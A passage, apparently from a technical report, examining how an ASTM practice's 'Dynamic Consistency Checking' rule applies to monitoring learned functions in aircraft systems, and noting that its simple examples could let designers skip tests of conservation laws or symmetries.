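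ASTM's practice comes closest to requiring a physical check. It states that the component receiving the data "shall perform Dynamic Consistency Checking on all data", which it defines as comparing independent measurements "using known models of behavior". Comparing an aircraft's reported speed with its change in position would fit that definition. The rule covers the learned function's own output only if the monitor examines that output directly. ASTM's examples are much simpler, such as rejecting a compass heading outside 0 to 360 degrees or detecting a corrupted message. A designer could interpret the rule as requiring only checks like these and never test a conservation law or a symmetry.
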